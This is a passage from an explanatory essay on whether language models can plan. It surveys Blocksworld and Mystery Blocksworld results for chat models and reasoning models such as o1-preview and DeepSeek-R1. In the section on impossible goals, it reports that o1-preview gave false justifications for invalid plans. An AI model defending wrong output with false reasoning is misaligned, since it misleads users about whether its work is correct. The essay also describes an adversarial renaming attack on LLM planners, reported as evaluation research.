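The models in all of these comparisons may differ in ways other than tuning. A better comparison tests a single base model before and after tuning. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, though with exams rather than planning problems. On the multiple-choice sections, the base model averaged 73.7 percent and the RLHF version averaged 74.0 percent (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023).

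Some individual exam scores changed more than the average. The score on the quantitative part of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, rose from 57.5 to 67.5 percent, and the score on a chemistry olympiad paper rose from 51.7 to 63.3 percent. The score on the mathematics part of the SAT fell from 91.4 to 86.2 percent. Each exam has few questions, so some of these changes are noise. OpenAI concluded that the later training does not substantially change what the base model can do.

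These figures make it unlikely that RLHF did broad damage to GPT-4. They are weaker evidence about planning, because a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, while a plan is a sequence of actions that fails if any of them is wrong. OpenAI did not compare the two versions on written answers, because its way of collecting them probably favours a model that follows instructions. A planning test would have had the same problem.

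Tuning can harm a model, but reinforcement learning is not necessarily the cause. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) tuned the same partly trained models for mathematics in different ways. SFT lowered their scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left the scores essentially unchanged. The reinforcement learning was not RLHF, so the result may not carry over, but it is a reason not to blame RLHF for every loss in a chat model.

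Researchers usually can't separate the effects of the training stages in open models. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasting, compares base and tuned versions of Meta's models and warns that the effect of RLHF can't be separated from those of instruction tuning, safety filtering and training on formats, because Meta releases no intermediate versions. The same warning applies to Dynomight's Llama models and to results that favour tuning, such as one in *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024), where the tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 9B beat the base version at AlfWorld with ReAct prompts.

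### Planning inside the network

Another way to look for a hidden ability is to examine what happens inside the model. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) did this in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. But they use "planning" in a different sense. They say a model plans if it represents a later part of its output in advance and that representation shapes what it writes before reaching that part, and that it improvises otherwise.

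Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose the model is about to write token yₙ. It is planning for a later token yₘ if, at an earlier position, it has an internal feature that passes two tests:

- The feature promotes yₘ, meaning that yₘ is among the tokens it favours most.
- Suppressing the feature changes yₙ, changes at least one token between yₙ and yₘ, and removes yₘ from the output.

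In one programming exercise, the model has to sort pairs by their second element. The correct line of code contains a comma and, a few tokens later, the number 1, Python's index for the second element. When the model is about to write the comma, a feature that promotes "1" is already active. If the researchers suppress that feature, the model closes the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program fails.

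The researchers examined 60 simple Python exercises that the tuned model had solved. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and the results for the rest were unclear. The base model solved all 11 of the improvised exercises but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. Sometimes the base model planned for the wrong thing. In an exercise about tetrahedral numbers, it had features for both the correct "2" and a wrong minus sign, and it wrote the correct formula once the researchers suppressed the feature for the minus sign. They concluded that instruction tuning refines planning that the base model already does.

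That is roughly the opposite of masking, but the design could not have detected masking. The test used only exercises that the tuned model had solved, so the base model could tie with it but not beat it. Detecting a masked ability would also have required exercises that the base model solved and the tuned model didn't. The 13 planned exercises may also simply have been harder.

Planning in this sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for solving a planning problem. A model could represent "stack orange on red" from the first word and still clear the wrong block, as GPT-4 did. It could also reach a valid plan by choosing one good action at a time. Even detecting planning ahead would be difficult with this method in Blocksworld, because the test is inconclusive when the later token already appears in the prompt, as nearly every word of a Blocksworld plan does.

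### How much masking could explain

Rough counterparts of the prompting methods that greatly improved GPT-4o's chess did very little for GPT-4 in Blocksworld. A solved example made no difference, and neither did writing out the state before and after every action, which should help as much as repeating the moves of a chess game. The Blocksworld experiments used a different model and one example instead of three, and a better prompt may exist.

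Base models give more direct evidence, because they have had no chat training that could hide a planning ability. GPT-3 and BLOOM solved almost no problems, even when given a worked example to continue, a kind of prompt that suits base models. If Kambhampati's report about the Instruct model is right, it extends this result to a stronger model that had some tuning but no chat format. It is therefore unlikely that the chat format alone hid a large block-stacking ability in models up to GPT-3.5. The Instruct test can't rule out a small loss, or damage from any tuning the Instruct and chat models shared.

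GPT-4 is harder to judge. It solved a third of the problems after RLHF, and its base model might have solved more or fewer. The exam results make it unlikely that the base model solved far more, but none of those exams required the model to produce a sequence of actions.

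## Ten chat models on the same problems with the words changed

Chat models improved a lot on the 600 Blocksworld problems between 2023 and September 2024. GPT-4 had the best score in 2023, when it solved about a third of the problems. The best of the ten models that Valmeekam and colleagues compared in 2024 solved almost two thirds. Their argument that such models still cannot plan robustly therefore relies mostly on a matching set of 600 Mystery Blocksworld problems. An early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released in September 2024, beat all ten chat models on both sets.

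### Scores with and without the familiar words

Each model received the problems in English, once without a solved example (zero-shot) and once with one (one-shot). The table gives the number solved out of 600.

| Model | Blocksworld, zero-shot | Blocksworld, one-shot | Mystery, zero-shot | Mystery, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 376 | 284 | 5 | 21 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 289 | 0 | 8 |
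| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 346 | 0 | 19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 241 | 138 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 170 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 210 | 206 | 1 | 26 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 205 | 76 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 143 | 101 | no score | no score |
| GPT-4o mini | 53 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 3 | 68 | 0 of 500 | 2 of 500 |

LLaMA 3.1 405B scored highest on the plain problems, at 62.6 percent, and GPT-4 scored highest on Mystery, at 4.3 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro has no Mystery score because a safety filter blocked the prompts, so the finding that no model reached 5 percent covers only the other nine models.

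All ten models were trained with RLHF, yet LLaMA 3.1 405B solved seven times as many plain problems as GPT-4o mini, so the presence of RLHF cannot explain the differences in their scores.

The solved example had opposite effects on the two sets. On the plain problems it clearly lowered the scores of six models, and LLaMA 3 70B lost almost two thirds of its successes. On Mystery Blocksworld, nine models together solved 101 problems with an example and 7 without one. Valmeekam and colleagues do not explain this. Models may tend to copy the example's moves, which would lower their scores on problems they could have solved unaided and raise them on problems they could rarely solve otherwise. Many short Blocksworld plans have the same outline, so repeating the example's verbs with different letters will sometimes give a valid plan.

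### One plan in two vocabularies

Mystery Blocksworld uses "harmony" for an empty hand, "province" for a clear block, "planet" for a block on the table, "pain" for holding a block, and "craves" for one block being on another.

In the problem from the first section, blue sits on orange and the goal is orange on blue. In the Mystery version, red, blue, orange and yellow become a, b, c and d. At the start, b craves c and there is harmony. Objects a, c and d have "planet", and a, b and d have "province". The goal is for c to crave b.

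| Plain step | Mystery step | Facts it needs | Facts it makes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack blue from orange | Feast b from c | b craves c; province b; harmony | pain b; province c |
| Put down blue | Succumb b | pain b | province b; planet b; harmony |
| Pick up orange | Attack c | province c; planet c; harmony | pain c |
| Stack orange on blue | Overcome c from b | province b; pain c | c craves b; province c; harmony |

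Someone who has never heard of Blocksworld can find this plan by working backwards from the goal. Only "overcome" makes one object crave another, so the plan must end with "overcome c from b", which needs pain c. "Attack c" would make that true, but it needs province c, which is false at the start. "Feast b from c" makes province c true but removes the harmony that "attack" also needs, and "succumb b" restores it.

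### The argument for approximate retrieval

Kambhampati uses "approximate retrieval" to mean that a chat model completes its prompt with text that resembles its training text, rather than looking up stored answers as a database would. The completion is often right if the training text contains enough similar cases. This can look like reasoning because the web contains conclusions as well as the facts behind them. For example, a person who has read why manhole covers are round can give the reason without working it out.

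The Mystery results support this view through a short argument:

1. Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner. Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in both versions and took the same average time.
2. Chat models solve many of the plain problems and very few of the renamed ones.
3. The logic is the same in both, so their success on the plain problems must depend on what they associate with the names.
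4. Reasoning from the stated rules would not depend on such associations, so the successes come from retrieval.

Two results from 2023 support the same conclusion. When Valmeekam and colleagues retested InstructGPT-3 on problems it had solved, with a different solved example in the prompt, its accuracy fell even further. They also gave GPT-4's Mystery plans to LPG, the planner that repairs rough plans. GPT-4's plain Blocksworld plans had cut LPG's search almost in half. Starting from the Mystery plans, LPG took 16.1 steps on average, slightly more than when it started from nothing (15.8), so GPT-4's failed Mystery plans were not close to correct.

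The fourth step is the weak point. A model could reason from the rules and still do better with helpful names than with confusing ones, so a drop in its score wouldn't prove that it relies only on retrieval. A fall from 60 percent to 40 would fit a model that reasons less reliably when the words are strange, but a fall to zero is much harder to explain that way.

Kambhampati also makes an argument from computation, which does not depend on Mystery Blocksworld. A language model spends a constant amount of time on each token, but hard planning problems need more search than easy ones, so he concludes that the model cannot be searching. It will answer an undecidable question (one that no program can settle in every case) as quickly as a trivial one, with no guarantee that either answer is correct. He adds that asking the model to "pause" does not change this.

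This is a good reason to distrust a model that answers a hard problem immediately. But total computation grows with the number of tokens, so a model that writes out its working, as reasoning models do, uses more computation on harder problems.

The argument also fits Blocksworld badly. Finding the shortest plan can take search, but the tests accept any valid plan, and you can make one by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) note in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* that this plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest one. Each step takes little computation, so a constant amount per token should be enough. The argument can't explain why renaming matters either, since the model uses the same amount of computation per token on both versions.

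### Other explanations for the drop

Researchers have tried several other versions of the prompt, mostly on GPT-4. These are GPT-4's scores from the 2023 study, out of 600.

| Prompt | Familiar names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| English, one example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| English, one example with every state written out | 214 | 54 | not tested |
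| PDDL, no example | 106 | 3 | not tested |
| PDDL, one example | 75 | 17 | not tested |

GPT-4 did worse with random letters and digits than with misleading words, which suggests that misleading meanings are not the main obstacle. If they were blocking reasoning that the model could otherwise do, it should have done better with random strings, which have no meaning to suppress. The test is imperfect, because long random strings are awkward to copy and easy to mix up.

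Better evidence of interference comes from a later reasoning model. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, gave QwQ-32B, an open model from the Qwen team, 300 four-block problems in 15 different vocabularies. Its accuracy ranged from 5 to 47 percent across the vocabularies. It did worst when the new words made sense together in some other setting, such as "plant" and "harvest", and better when they did not fit together. Adding random noise to the model's early internal representations of the words raised its accuracy, which makes sense if their usual meanings were interfering.

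So a score in the "attack, feast" vocabulary partly reflects that choice of words. But interference is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because QwQ-32B solved 96 percent of the plain problems and its score fell by half even with the easiest vocabulary. Random strings are also a less useful check than they were. QwQ-32B identified the problems written in them as Blocksworld and answered after about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000, so its training data probably included some version of the Mystery problems.

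Kharlapenko and colleagues also found that, over thousands of tokens of reasoning, the model's representation of a word like "attack" moves towards one that the corresponding action has in every vocabulary. The same happened when the base model behind QwQ-32B read QwQ-32B's reasoning, so the ability to give a word a new meaning from context seems to come from ordinary text prediction. A chat model that writes its plan without reasoning first has little chance to use this ability.

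Ambiguous wording may explain part of the drop, but it can't be the main cause. English is less exact than PDDL, and "overcome c from b" is an odd way to describe putting c on b. The two English prompts also differ in more than vocabulary, since the plain one describes the rules in everyday sentences while the Mystery one lists the facts that each action requires, adds and removes. The PDDL prompts avoid both problems because they are exact and only the names change, yet GPT-4 still fell from solving 106 problems to 3 without an example and from 75 to 17 with one.

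The scoring software might also have misread valid plans, though this seems unlikely for GPT-4, since Valmeekam and colleagues found that the models used only the actions listed in the prompt. Kharlapenko and colleagues report that Llama Nemotron, another reasoning model, often worked out a correct plan but wrote it in a form their software could not read, so its score of 48 percent on plain Blocksworld is too low. Gemini 1 Pro solved 3 plain problems without an example to follow and 68 with one, which may have a similar cause, though nobody seems to have checked.

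### Supplying the translation

The most direct check was to tell the model what the words mean. In 2024 Valmeekam and colleagues added a key to the Mystery prompt that gave the ordinary meaning of every fact and action. They invited the model to plan in those terms and then translate the plan back. GPT-4 solved 10 percent of the problems this way. Language models translate well and GPT-4 could solve 35 percent of the plain problems, so a model able to combine the two skills should have come close to 35 percent.

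Translation errors could explain some of the shortfall. To explain all of it, they would have to affect about one action in five in a typical six-step plan, which seems like a lot when the key has only four action names. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 could not reliably combine two abilities, and of the results from these checks, it is the hardest to reconcile with a hidden general planner. It would be more informative if the researchers had reported where the other 90 percent went wrong.

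Reasoning models also do worse when the words are changed, though the effect is milder. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, replaced the Blocksworld names with random English words. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 89 to 56 percent and that of OpenAI's o4-mini from 92 to 44. They also trained a small model to invent especially confusing names, which lowered DeepSeek-R1's score to 33 percent. But when they first asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out the ordinary meaning of each name, it recovered most of the meanings, and it planned much better when given the problem in its own translation.

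These results make a drop in score weaker evidence of retrieval. A model that solves 56 percent of problems written in random words is clearly using the rules in some way, even though its score depends on the names. For the chat models of 2023 and 2024, the evidence of retrieval is how close to zero their scores fell.

Qwen 2.5-72B, a chat model of the same generation, fell less. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave it the same 40 Blocksworld problems in PDDL while replacing more and more of the names with meaningless tokens. It solved 67.5 percent with the familiar names, 47.5 percent with half of them replaced and 40 percent with all of them replaced. The problems were easier than PlanBench's. Half of those in the pool they came from had plans of four steps or fewer, and about one in eight had a goal that was already true at the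 start. With only 40 problems, the true figure for full renaming could be anywhere from 26 to 55 percent. Still, the gradual decline suggests that the model could plan but did so less reliably without familiar names.

### Five people and one Mystery problem each

Kambhampati's group tested whether Mystery Blocksworld is too confusing for people by giving five of them one problem each. Each person wrote a plan and then translated it into a form that software could check. They received $10 for taking part and another $15 for a valid plan, and all five succeeded. Kambhampati takes this to show that people have a slow, deliberate way of thinking that they would rather not use but will use if paid.

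The study shows that people can solve these problems, but five participants are too few to tell how often. If only half of all people could do it, there would still be a 3 percent chance that all five participants would succeed. The participants could also take time over their plan, whereas the models had to give only the actions under the zero-shot prompt.

### Worked reasoning in the prompt

Chain-of-thought prompting gives a model some of that time. The user either asks the model to reason step by step or includes solved examples with the reasoning written out, hoping the model will apply the same procedure to a new problem.

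On Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved 54 problems (9 percent) when the example spelled out the state before and after every action, compared with 26 after an ordinary example. The score doubled, by more than chance would explain, though 9 percent is still low and Valmeekam and colleagues did not consider the improvement significant. The same prompt made almost no difference on the plain problems. Writing out the states seems to have helped where GPT-4 could not rely on familiar words and had to apply the rules.

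Stechly and colleagues tested whether a model can learn a whole procedure this way. Their prompts ranged from advice for any problem to instructions for one very narrow type of problem. They gave the models 261 of the easiest Blocksworld problems, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. The solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order the goal specifies.

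| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 19.1% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 21.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary Blocksworld examples | 13.7% | 16.4% | 6.1% |
| Examples with every state written out | 15.3% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| Examples of the unstack-everything recipe | 37.1% | 37.1% | 51.3% |
| Ordinary single-stack examples | 18.0% | 15.7% | 8.8% |
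| Single-stack examples with reasoning | 40.6% | 24.5% | 59.3% |

General advice hardly helped. The prompt written specifically for this kind of problem raised GPT-4's accuracy from 4 to 59 percent, but accuracy fell sharply as the stacks grew. The examples in the prompt had stacks of two or three blocks, while the test stacks had between 3 and 20. The researchers tested each prompt on the full range of problems it was meant for and found a meaningful gain only for the narrowest kinds. Goals in alphabetical order were the easiest. Kambhampati reports 12 valid plans out of 12 for alphabetical stacks of 4 to 15 blocks, and attributes this to language models being good at continuing patterns.

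Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models matched patterns and did not learn a procedure. They slightly overstate the case when they write that only the most specific prompt came near the 59 percent. GPT-4 reached 51 percent on the same problems with the recipe for all of Blocksworld, and Claude 3 Opus did better with that recipe than with the specific prompt. The models could evidently follow a fairly general recipe when the stack was short, but they did not carry it over to tall stacks.

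Small errors that add up over a long plan might explain the collapse with height. Stechly and colleagues tested this idea with arithmetic, where they could check every possible step. They built long expressions from operations on single digits, in which every intermediate result was also a single digit. There are only 118 such operations, and all five models they tried got every one right. GPT-4 Turbo still failed on long expressions, even with worked examples. Errors in the individual operations can't be the reason, although the model could still have lost track of the brackets.

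The results were different on a coin task, in which the prompt lists who flips a coin and who doesn't, and the model has to determine whether it is still heads up. With worked examples, GPT-4 Turbo got every problem right with up to four people and stayed above 90 percent accuracy until there were about 30. It could extend a procedure well beyond its examples when it only had to keep track of one thing, whereas Blocksworld requires keeping track of every block.

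Newer chat models gain more from reasoning before they answer. When it could reason first, GPT-4.1, a chat model from 2025, solved 92 percent of the four-block problems used by Kharlapenko and colleagues and 18 percent of their Mystery versions. These scores are well above anything in the 2024 table, but they still differ by 74 percentage points. GPT-4.1 also wrote about seven times as much for the Mystery problems. On harder problems from a planning competition, it solved 20 with the usual names and none after renaming, while the reasoning model GPT-5 solved 205 and 152, according to *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025).

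### Replies that contained no plan

A planning score also drops when a model does not attempt a plan, which can happen for more reasons in chat models than in base models. In 2023 the GPT-3.5 chat model solved none of the 600 Mystery problems, which use misleading names, when they were given in English. For most of them it replied, falsely, that the problem had no solution. InstructGPT-3, which had SFT but no reinforcement learning, solved 14 of the same problems. The difference is too large to be chance, and it is one of the few signs in these experiments that chat training might have lowered a planning score. But the training may have made the model less likely to attempt a plan rather than less able to find one. GPT-3.5 might also have solved a handful if the researchers had insisted on a plan.

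This does not explain the zeros in the 2024 table. Valmeekam and colleagues report that the models before o1 almost never called a problem impossible, whether or not it was. Those models wrote plans, but the plans were wrong.

Gemini 1.5 Pro's missing score has another cause. Valmeekam and colleagues write that the model refused to answer and claimed that a reply would be harmful. But the output they reproduce is only a list of automatic safety ratings, with the probability of "dangerous content" rated medium and safety listed as the reason for stopping. Words such as "attack" and "pain" presumably triggered it. This looks like a filter around the model, not a judgement that the model learned from human feedback. Either way, it doesn't measure planning, so the researchers were right to leave the cells empty instead of entering zeros.

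*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, later reported a score for the missing model under more generous conditions. Given 16 solved examples in PDDL, an October 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 22.3 percent of a Mystery Blocksworld set. The researchers then had the model check its own plan action by action, write down each resulting state and try again if it found a mistake. With five checks of each plan and a majority vote, it solved 37.8 percent. When the validator VAL replaced the model's own checks, the score was 37.3 percent, so the model's checks were about as useful as perfect ones.

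A model can copy much more from sixteen examples than from one, so copying may account for some of the initial 22 percent score. The gain from checking is harder to explain as retrieval, because the model has to compare each action with the stated rules to find a mistake in a plan made of misleading words. A chat model with RLHF did that well enough to raise its score by more than half.

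## OpenAI's o1 on the same test set

o1-preview, the early version of o1 that OpenAI released in September 2024, solved 587 of the 600 Blocksworld problems, or 97.8 percent. The best chat model had solved 62.6 percent. The problems were the same, but OpenAI had added a new kind of reinforcement learning to the model's training.

*(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) describes reasoning models as receiving all the training that chat models receive, including RLHF, plus additional training. If that is true of o1-preview, RLHF does not prevent a model from solving these problems. It is harder to show that the additional training caused the improvement, because o1-preview also writes a long chain of reasoning before each answer, and OpenAI did not disclose which base model it used.

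### How OpenAI and DeepSeek trained their reasoning models

According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), large-scale reinforcement learning taught o1 to use its chain of thought, and accuracy rose steadily with more training and with more time spent on each answer. On the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 9.3 percent of problems on the first try and o1-preview 44.6 percent. OpenAI did not describe the training problems or how it rewarded the answers. It said it does not train the hidden reasoning on user preferences, because it wants to be able to monitor that reasoning in its natural form.

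The Chinese company DeepSeek published much more about its own reasoning model, R1. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) first describes R1-Zero, an experimental version made from a base model without any SFT. The prompt asks the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each in its own tags. A program rewards correct answers and the right format, but does not constrain the reasoning itself.

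The model writes a group of answers to each question, and the algorithm compares them with one another. If answer i receives reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, and correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. Each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that already gets some answers right, as Kambhampati and colleagues stress.

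R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during this training. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, though it wasn't directly rewarded for either. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* notes that the base model's training data could have included outputs from OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have built on a good deal of worked reasoning already in that data.

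R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the full R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning and SFT. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that a reward model for human preferences enters only in the last stage, after the model has learned to reason. That stage raised the AIME score from 78.1 to 79.8 percent and the AlpacaEval score, which is based on a judge's preferences between answers, from 62.1 to 87.6. It also included reasoning problems, so these figures don't isolate the effect of human preferences, but R1 had most of its mathematical ability before the last stage.

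### Scores when the words change

Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini within a week of their release. The group later added results for DeepSeek-R1 to its public code page, *LLMs and Planning*. The table gives the percentage of problems solved without an example in the prompt.

| Test | o1-preview | o1-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 600 problems | 97.8 | 56.6 | 99.1 |
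| Mystery Blocksworld, 600 problems | 52.8 | 19.1 | 43.3 |
| The same with random strings, 600 problems | 37.3 | 3.5 | 25.8 |
| Larger Blocksworld problems, 110 | 23.6 | 10 | 53.6 |

(The 2025 article by Kambhampati and colleagues has slightly lower figures for R1 on the first two tests, 97 and 42.6 percent.)

No chat model in the 2024 comparison had reached 5 percent on Mystery Blocksworld, so 52.8 percent was a very large advance. o1-mini solved fewer plain problems than LLaMA 3.1 405B, the best chat model (340 against 376), but far more Mystery problems (115 against 5). Whatever OpenAI changed in o1-mini helped most on problems without the familiar words.

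A solved example lowered o1-preview's Mystery score from 317 problems to 247, though it had raised the scores of most chat models. This makes sense if many of the chat models' few successes came from copying the example, while o1-preview mostly worked from the rules. Its published reply to the blue-and-orange problem in Mystery words looks like work from the rules, since it correctly lists the facts that each of the four actions needs, adds and deletes.

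Valmeekam and colleagues made the random-string version to check for contamination. They generated new names, such as "wio5amhq7814n006" for unstacking a block, and wrote a new prompt. If o1-preview had only memorised the published Mystery problems, its score should have fallen to about zero, but it still solved 224 of 600. Some contamination remains possible, because the problems reused the old arrangements of blocks, and a model trained on text about Mystery Blocksworld may recognise a strange set of rules as Blocksworld with the names changed. But the chat models could have been trained on the same text, and they still did poorly.

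### Larger problems

The 110 larger problems, with up to 20 blocks, need between 20 and 40 steps. o1-preview solved 26 of them, mostly ones that needed fewer than 28 steps.

That is a much steeper fall than occasional slips would produce. If the small problems had taken only four steps on average, a 97.8 percent success rate would mean about 99.4 percent accuracy per step, and a 40-step plan would still succeed 80 percent of the time. The small problems took more than four steps on average, which makes the fall even harder to explain by slips. The comparison is somewhat unfair to o1-preview, since problems with more blocks have more facts to track, and these prompts were in PDDL instead of English.

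One published answer illustrates what went wrong. Six blocks start in a tower that runs, from bottom to top, a, c, e, f, b, d, and must end in one that runs e, f, a, c, b, d. o1-preview gave a plan of 22 actions. It correctly takes d and b off the tower, but the fourth action stacks b on c, which is impossible because e is still on top of c. The plan then puts d on b, although b has to move again later. If b goes on the table instead and d stays where it is, the plan is valid and takes 20 actions. o1-preview followed the standard method of taking the tower apart and rebuilding it from the bottom, but tried to place two blocks too early.

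A cap on reasoning could explain some of these failures. Valmeekam and colleagues noticed that the number of reasoning tokens rose with plan length on the Mystery problems but levelled off on harder problems. They suspected that OpenAI limited the tokens in this early version, which "may be artificially deflating" both its cost and its best performance. o1-preview may instead have had no general procedure that it could continue for longer. The number of tokens also did not track how many states a search program would have to examine, which is evidence against a systematic search, although a cap would obscure that relationship too.

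DeepSeek-R1 solved 59 of the 110 problems, more than twice as many as o1-preview, although it did worse on both renamed sets. So o1-preview's low score at this length did not reflect a general limit of reasoning models, even those of that generation. We can't tell from this comparison why o1-preview failed, because the two models differ in both training and how long they can reason.

In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, a fuller evaluation, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) also put o1-preview in a loop with a checker, much as they had done with GPT-4 and VAL. Its score on the larger problems rose from 23.6 to 98.2 percent, which shows that o1-preview could produce valid long plans, but not reliably on the first attempt. The result does not rule out a cap on reasoning tokens, since each attempt gets a new allowance. As with GPT-4, much of the gain could be luck, since 15 independent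 tries at 23.6 percent each would solve about 98 percent of problems. But o1-preview rarely solved the longest problems unaided, so the error messages probably helped on those.

In the same evaluation, o1-preview solved 94 percent of problems in Logistics, where GPT-4 had solved 14 percent, so its improvement was not limited to Blocksworld. It solved only 12.7 percent in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. Sokoban is harder partly because, unlike in Blocksworld, some moves can't be undone. A box pushed into a corner stays there, so one careless push can make the goal unreachable.

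### Goals that cannot be reached

OpenAI's researchers had promoted o1 partly for its ability to recognise when a problem has no solution. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this on their 100 problems with contradictory goals. The table shows how o1-preview replied, and how often it wrongly called one of the 600 solvable problems impossible.

| Reply | Blocksworld | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly called an impossible problem impossible | 27% | 16% |
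| Gave an empty plan for an impossible problem | 19% | 5% |
| Gave a full plan for an impossible problem | 54% | 79% |
| Wrongly called a solvable problem impossible | 0% | 11.5% |

On the plain problems, o1-preview was right whenever it declared a problem impossible, but it missed most of the impossible ones. On the random-string problems, it declared 16 percent of the impossible ones impossible, but also 11.5 percent of the solvable ones. With only 100 impossible problems, a gap that small could be chance, so there is no good evidence that it could tell the two kinds apart.

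The researchers counted empty plans as wrong because, in PDDL, an empty plan means that the goal is already true. This follows the rules, but some of those replies may have been a clumsy way of giving up. Counting every empty plan as correct would raise the plain score to 46 percent.

The prompt also made the test harder. It instructed o1-preview to find a plan and write only that plan, in PDDL, and didn't mention that a problem might have no plan. A model trained to follow instructions could produce a plan because of those instructions alone. It would be useful to know how o1-preview did when told that some problems were impossible.

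Some of its replies are hard to excuse this way. In one, o1-preview wrote that a goal condition counted because it had been true at some point during the plan. In another, it wrote that a was on c because a was on b and b was on c. The prompt's exact definitions rule out both readings. Valmeekam and colleagues joke that o1 had gone from hallucinating to gaslighting, and a false justification does make an impossible plan harder for a user to reject.

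### What each answer cost

o1-preview was slow and expensive for puzzles of this size.

| | Average time, Blocksworld | Average time, random strings | Cost per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 40.4 seconds | 111.1 seconds | $42.12 |
| o1-mini | 10.8 seconds | not reported | $3.69 |
| Fast Downward | 0.265 seconds | 0.265 seconds | practically nothing |

GPT-4o cost $0.65 per 100 problems, about a sixty-fifth of o1-preview's price. OpenAI charged for the reasoning tokens, which users could neither see nor limit. The group spent $1,897.55 on the o1 experiments in less than a week.

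Valmeekam and colleagues argue that a planner that is 150 times faster and always right is the better tool whenever someone can write the problem in PDDL, and that a chat model can often write the PDDL. This is plainly true for Blocksworld. The 2025 version of their fuller evaluation, *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities*, adds a case study in which other methods matched o1 at the same cost per answer.

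The argument about o1's price soon became outdated. Kambhampati and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 cost $2.07 per 100 problems, about a twentieth of o1-preview's price, and scored almost as well on plain Blocksworld. It still did not guarantee that its plans were valid.

### What could explain the jump

o1-preview differed from the chat models both in its training and in how much it wrote before answering. The two are hard to separate, because the training is what teaches a model to use the extra writing. Chat models had also been told to think step by step, which barely helped them in Blocksworld.

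*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, made a more direct comparison between closely related models. The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 against the chat model DeepSeek-V3, on four kinds of puzzle. They gave both sides of each pair the same total number of tokens. The models without long reasoning could use theirs for many separate attempts, and a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was right. These models did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, even though the scoring favoured many attempts. More computation alone therefore does not explain the advantage, and it matters that training has taught the model to use its tokens in one connected chain.

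Copying the style of that chain may not be enough. DeepSeek also trained smaller, "distilled" models to imitate R1's outputs, with no reinforcement learning of their own. One with 32 billion parameters solved 81 percent of the plain four-block problems used by Kharlapenko and colleagues but only 8 percent of one Mystery version, on which it wrote about 8,500 tokens per problem. Another with 70 billion parameters fell from 66 to 10 percent. QwQ-32B, which also has 32 billion parameters but was trained with reinforcement learning, did much better than the first on both versions, but it also reasoned for about twice as long on the Mystery problems that it solved. However, Kambhampati and colleagues mention other distilled models that match or beat the model they learned from.

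Kambhampati's group explains the jump using part of the earlier idea of approximate retrieval. In its account, during training a checker picks out the reasoning that led to correct answers, and the model learns to produce more of it. The checker's work becomes part of what the model can recall, which the group calls "compiling reasoning into retrieval". The group expects such a model to do well on problems up to the size it trained on and fail on larger ones unless it trains on those too.

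This fits o1-preview's steep fall on larger problems. It fits the random-string result less well, since 224 valid plans in a newly invented vocabulary can't come from recalling plans. They could come from recalling a method, such as writing out every fact after each action, but a method that works under any set of names is close to what most people mean by reasoning. The group itself wrote in 2025 that "the jury is still out" on whether reasoning models have moved beyond retrieval.

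### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The Apple paper is better known for what happened on its hardest puzzles, where the accuracy of every reasoning model fell to zero. The researchers could make each puzzle larger while its rules stayed the same:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one
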